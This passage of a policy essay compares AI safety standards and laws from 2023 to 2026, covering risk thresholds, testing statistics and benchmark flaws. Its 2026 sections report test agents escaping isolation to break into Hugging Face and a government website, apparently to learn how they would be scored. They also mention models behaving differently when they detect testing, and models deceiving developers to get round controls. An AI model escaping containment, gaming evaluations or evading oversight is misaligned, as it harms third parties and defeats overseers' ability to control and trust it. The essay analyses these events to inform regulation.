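In the table, waiting for an answer is better than adopting a rule that nobody can repeal, which supports the 17 researchers' caution about highly committal policy. It is slightly worse than adopting a rule that officials can repeal. The worst choice is waiting without learning anything, which Casper and colleagues fear governments are doing.

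Their argument can even justify a standard that seems too expensive. Suppose there is only a one-in-four chance that the danger is real. The average yearly chance of a catastrophe is then 0.25%, below the break-even point, and trying the standard for two years loses an expected $0.05 billion. But if the trial reveals the danger, officials will keep the standard for another eight years and gain $1.6 billion. A one-in-four chance of that gain is worth $0.4 billion, so the trial is worth $0.35 billion overall. A real trial would teach officials less, because two years of test records would not reveal the yearly chance of a catastrophe. They might still learn how often models break into test networks and whether the standard catches them.

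### The objection that the inputs are invented

All these figures are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a government's figures to be little better. The break-even probability in the first calculation is 33% a year if the damage is $10 billion and the standard averts 3% of it, but 0.033% if the damage is $1 trillion and the standard averts 30%. These answers differ by a factor of a thousand, and an official could choose inputs that give the answer they want.

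The calculation also fails when the possible loss is enormous. Valuing each of the world's eight billion lives at $1 million would put the loss from human extinction at $8,000 trillion. A measure that cost $1 trillion a year and averted 30% of that loss would pay for itself if the yearly probability of extinction were about 0.04%. This reasoning would justify almost any restriction, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

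They are right that such a calculation should not decide whether to halt AI development. It is more useful for showing which figure people disagree about. Developers can report what a test costs, and researchers can measure how many simulated attacks a safeguard stops. People who still disagree about the standard can then tell whether they differ over the size of the damage or its probability.

Some measures are worth having whatever the chance of catastrophe. The testing standard would be one of them if it also prevented $0.1 billion of ordinary fraud each year. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies of this kind, but a government that adopted nothing else could end up with too little protection. Suppose a stricter standard cost $1 billion a year, prevented no fraud and averted 90% of the $100 billion loss. The government would reject it because it would not be worth having if the chance of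 the accident were zero. If the yearly chance were really 5%, rejecting it would cost the public an expected $3.5 billion a year, after subtracting the cost of the standard.

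## AI standards written so far, 2023 to 2026

The main AI standards and safety laws written by December 2026 tell developers to assess, document and report risks. None of those in the table sets a highest permitted probability of catastrophe, and nearly all leave the developer or user to decide how much risk is acceptable.

| Standard | What it prescribes | Who decides what risk is acceptable | Does it bind? |
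|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Process | The organisation using it | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Process | The organisation using it | Only if a contract or law requires it |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter (2025) | Process, with a duty to hold back a model that exceeds the developer's own limit | The developer | The code is voluntary, but the law behind it binds |
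| California SB 53 (2025) | Process | The developer | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2026) | Process | The developer | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Process, with yearly audits | The developer | From January 2028 |
| Developers' own safety frameworks | Capability thresholds | The developer | Only where a law enforces them |

### Standards for managing risk

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency responsible for measurement, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing. For example, a hospital that wanted to use software to read X-rays would put someone in charge, list the people whom mistakes could harm, choose tests, and decide what to do about any problems it found. NIST deliberately left each organization to decide how much risk to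 accept.

More than 240 organisations sent NIST comments while it was writing its AI Risk Management Framework. They had to agree on which steps would be useful, but not on how dangerous AI is. Politics can also change the text. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, although no new research had ruled out an effect of AI on them.

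ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for running an AI management system. A company writes a policy, assesses risks and effects on people, applies controls, audits itself and corrects what went wrong. An outside firm can then certify the company. Because the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, a certificate is evidence that it manages AI in an orderly way, but little evidence that its products are safe. The standard is based on consensus among national standards bodies, which voted on the text.

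European committees have been slow to reach even this kind of agreement. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk uses such as choosing job applicants, and regulators presume that a company complies if it follows a "harmonised" standard written for the purpose. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish these standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the high-risk rules, because legislators did not want to enforce them before companies knew how to follow them. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The committees had to settle matters such as how a company should check its training data and keep records, and disagreement about human extinction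 had little to do with the delay.

### The European code, step by step

For the most capable general-purpose models, the Commission instead appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. They finished the safety chapter in nine months, after several rounds of comments from companies, campaign groups and other experts. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) had observed a year earlier that there was no global consensus on what AI safety meant or how to measure it.

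The Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that regulators will treat a company that follows the code as complying with the AI Act, which reduces its paperwork and legal uncertainty. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

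The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the code, contains the procedure. For example, a developer might have a new model that is unusually good at finding security flaws.

The developer first writes a framework that defines tiers of risk and the safeguards each tier requires. One tier might cover a model that can break into an ordinary company's network without help, and the next a model that can break into a power grid. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. The developer also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It may use combined forecasts and surveys of AI experts for this estimate, which is the only purpose for which the code permits such surveys.

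Next it identifies the risks. Every signatory must consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The developer must also look for other risks and write scenarios, such as one in which criminals use the model to shut down a water company. It must take into account any relevant information that the EU's scientific panel of independent experts has passed on.

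The developer then analyses each risk. It gathers published research, records of past incidents and perhaps the views of an expert panel. It also tests the model and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. Under the code, the developer may express these estimates in numbers, such as a 1–2% chance of €1–5 billion in damage, or in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable by comparing its findings with its own criteria, with a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability. If the risk is too high, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If it decides to proceed, it sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and lists the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

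The developer would set the number for acceptable risk at this last decision. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and each estimates a 0.2% yearly chance of an attack that does €5 billion in damage. Each doubles the estimate to 0.4% as a safety margin. If one company accepts any risk below 1% and the other accepts none above 0.1%, the first may release its model while the second must add safeguards, even though both have followed the procedure. An official could reject the first company's reasons as inadequate, but the code gives no figure to check them against. The safety margin is also harder to justify than a boiler's, because the engineer who chose a boiler's safety factor knew roughly what pressure would burst it.

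CSET sees a benefit even in limits that companies set for themselves, because a company that fixes its criteria in advance can't quietly relax them just before a launch. This is better than having no criteria, but the code lets a company update its framework if it records what it changed and why. Officials could therefore see a late change, but the code wouldn't prevent it. The public would see less, because companies publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

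The drafters wrote the code before there was agreement on the size of these risks. Signatories accept the precautionary principle, particularly where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". They must also use methods that are at least state of the art, which the code defines as the forefront of research and practice. The requirements can therefore become stricter as research improves, without anyone rewriting the code. But officials must decide what counts as state of the art when researchers disagree about which tests to trust.

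### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 grew out of the expert report that followed the veto of SB 1047. In its analysis, the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the final text of the law.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The framework must describe how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it uses national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The last phrase uses "consensus" in a third sense, to mean agreement among the companies themselves.

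SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law doesn't set how probable such harm must be for the risk to count as material, so one developer could ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance that another would treat as urgent. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, but SB 53 does not.

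New York dropped a limit on deployment in the same way. In 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier article and closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

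Illinois added outside audits in a law that Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $3 million |
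| First official report on possible updates due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework. The cited version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the result. These protections are sensible, but they don't define how much risk is acceptable. If a lift company promised to inspect its cables once every ten years and did so, such an auditor could report full compliance. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, which might reveal that nobody there takes the framework seriously.

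Fines can create a similar problem. In New York, a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises demanding tests takes a legal risk it could avoid by making vague promises. Publishing the frameworks lets journalists and customers compare them, which reduces the temptation to be vague but probably doesn't remove it.

Levi and colleagues think the Illinois law adds to an emerging patchwork of state rules. Besides the audits, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) cites differences in whistleblower protections, which are stronger in Illinois than in California and absent from New York's law. The duties to publish frameworks and reports are much more alike, so a company is unlikely to write separate documents for each state.

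Legislators did not have to show that scientists agreed about catastrophe to write these measures. California's findings cite the governor's expert report and testimony at hearings, and say only that "there is concern" about catastrophic risks. New York's law repeats the phrase, and the Illinois bill has no findings. Expert assessment therefore influenced California's law, SB 53, and through it the others, but SB 53 cites no survey of AI researchers. California's legislators could rely on agreement about precautions, like that which Jonas Schuett and his colleagues had found among safety specialists in 2023.

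### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

State laws build on safety frameworks that the leading AI companies had already begun to write. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. These frameworks come closest to a performance standard for catastrophic risk because they tie safeguards to specific model abilities.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 rated a model "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. High required safeguards before release, and Critical also required them during development. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law starts at 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion, so an accident that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under the law but not severe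 harm under OpenAI's framework. Both thresholds are judgements about which harms deserve special treatment, and neither came from a scientific finding.

A company can also change its own threshold. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The state laws still allow this, but OpenAI must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The laws require a developer to keep its current promises but don't specify what it must promise.

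### Why limits are harder than processes

A government that wanted to set a limit might require an AI system that handles a hospital's drug orders to make a dangerous mistake in fewer than one order in 10,000. Someone would then have to show that a system met the limit.

If the true failure rate is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

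$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After a hundred passes without a failure, the hospital can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, the 95% upper bound. To lower that bound to one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 passes without a failure, or about 47,000 tests in total if the system failed once. Even that rate may be too high, since a system that handled a million orders a day could make up to a hundred dangerous mistakes in that time.

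Running thirty thousand tests may be feasible. If each took eight hours, one copy of the system would take 27 years to finish them, but a thousand copies could finish in ten days. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and represent real use, which is harder to achieve.

AI tests are often not independent, because developers produce many of them by rewording a few. If 30,000 tests are 300 situations, each phrased in a hundred ways, and the system responds the same way to every phrasing of a situation, the hospital has learned about only 300 situations. The upper bound is then 1%, a hundred times higher than it would be if all 30,000 tests were independent.

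Tests can also misrepresent real use. If 1% of real orders involve something no test included, such as two hospitals merging their records, and the system gets half of these wrong, its real failure rate is at least 0.5%, fifty times the limit, even if it passed every test. Attackers make this worse by looking for unusual requests that cause failures. Models that can detect when they are being tested may also behave differently in real use. Under the European code, developers should show that results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, but one suggested way is simply to document how the test differs from the real world.

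Showing that a model has crossed a capability threshold is easier than showing that it hasn't. If a model breaks into a secure test network once, it clearly can. Even if it fails a thousand times, a more skilful attacker might get it to succeed, because the testers may have given it poor tools or instructions.

Even tests that experts have checked can be badly flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that developers widely used to compare AI models. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen the problems to remove faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had checks that rejected correct answers. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

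The audit shows that at least 16% of the benchmark's problems (82 of 500) were faulty, but not that most were, because the 138 problems it examined were not a random sample. Bad checks made models look less capable than they were, while familiar problems made them look more capable. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 85%, a very capable model might have avoided them because the checks marked its correct answers wrong, and another might have triggered them by remembering answers. A rule that required developers to run the test and publish the results would have done less damage, and the published results might have helped to expose the faults.

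### What moved the rules in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Agents that were supposed to be isolated escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them.

Illinois signed the last of the three state laws five days before the break-in began, so the laws cannot have been a response to it. No survey had shown agreement about the danger by then, either. The break-in and similar incidents influenced the proposals that followed, which are stricter.

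In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and made a proposal on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. They suit a technology without settled tests, because the developer can choose its evidence and the regulator can look for weaknesses in it. But someone must still decide what "safe enough" means. Britain's safety regulator says workers should normally face a yearly risk of death of no more than one in 1,000, and no AI regulator has an equivalent limit. National rules might also benefit OpenAI by replacing several state ones, so the details of its proposal deserve a close reading.

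The federal government preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. In October the White House and several companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is also voluntary. Londono (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation. Members of both parties have proposed bills that would require audits, incident reports and tests before release, but none had become law by late November (Jonathan Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, 2026). The elections that month gave the Democrats control of both houses. Wiblin (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*) thinks an AI bill could probably get the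 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but that a two-thirds majority to override Trump's veto would be much harder to find.

On 10 November, after OpenAI's agents got into a government health website, the Australian government announced compulsory protections and a new regulator. The same day, it published 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reports. The government has not yet said which models the duties would cover or how large the penalties would be.

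California proposed the strictest measures. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would have the state set the baseline standards that companies now set for themselves. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that they would also require independent testing during training and after release, and let the state shut down a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design more capable AI. The announcement cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and attacked outside platforms. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a bill that required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. He chose four outside experts to advise on the new plan, so expert assessment played a part, but events seem to have changed his position more than any new measure of scientific opinion did.

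The break-in also exposed a gap in SB 53. The law mainly requires reports of incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report that its agents broke into another company's computers if nobody was hurt. Legislators left out some smaller failures that could give early warning of the catastrophes they feared. The November recommendations include wider incident reporting.

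An earlier federal order followed the same pattern. According to TechTarget, the Trump administration arranged voluntary early access to new models amid reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. The article contrasts this with the Delphi study, in which 272 experts also placed unemployment and the concentration of power among the most serious risks. Governments acted fastest on the risk they could see and already had security agencies to deal with. This helps explain why surveys had so little visible influence, but it is a poor way to set priorities, because some harms may occur without a smaller incident first.

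### Weak tests, incumbents and review clauses

The main case against early standards is that they may make the wrong methods permanent. The cigarette machines of the 1960s measured tar consistently for decades, but their readings were a poor guide to what smokers inhaled. A poor AI test could last in the same way, because companies would train models to pass it and auditors would build a business around it, giving both a reason to keep it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts that governments that respond too early may entrench ineffective policies.

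A numerical threshold can become outdated even if the test is sound. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European code's chairs wrote their chapter assuming that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, many of them far behind the leading ones, so the threshold would burden firms the drafters never had in mind.

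Standards can also protect established companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The state laws limit this effect by reserving their main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Established companies' influence over the wording is harder to avoid. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about who could be an auditor and how to protect company secrets. Those concerns are reasonable, but companies that did not yet exist could not raise theirs. The European code defines best practice as what providers of the most advanced models accept among themselves.

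Independent experts are also scarce. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Governments that exclude everyone with ties to AI companies may get rules written by people who do not understand the systems.

Supporters of the state laws reply that rules about process lock in less than detailed rules do. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Carnegie report likewise presents SB 53 as a useful way to produce evidence for later policy. This argument is persuasive for publication and incident reports, which remain useful when the technology changes, but less persuasive for any particular test.

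Review clauses offer further protection, and all the state laws have them. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, taking account of scientific literature and accepted standards. New York and Illinois require yearly reports that may recommend amendments. In Europe, the code's chairs asked for reviews about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

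Most of these clauses require an official to recommend a change but don't require anyone to make it. In California the legislature would still have to pass a bill, much as Congress had to act before the saccharin warning could be removed. New York's new office can make some rules itself, which should be faster. None of the AI laws includes a mechanism as strong as the ozone treaty's, which let member countries tighten a limit by a two-thirds vote that bound every member.

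The reviews have also started later than they were needed. California's emergency office will publish its first summary of incident reports in January 2027, and the first recommendations on definitions are due the same month. Newsom proposed replacing much of the state's approach six weeks earlier, before the state had published any of the evidence that the existing law was meant to provide for the next one.
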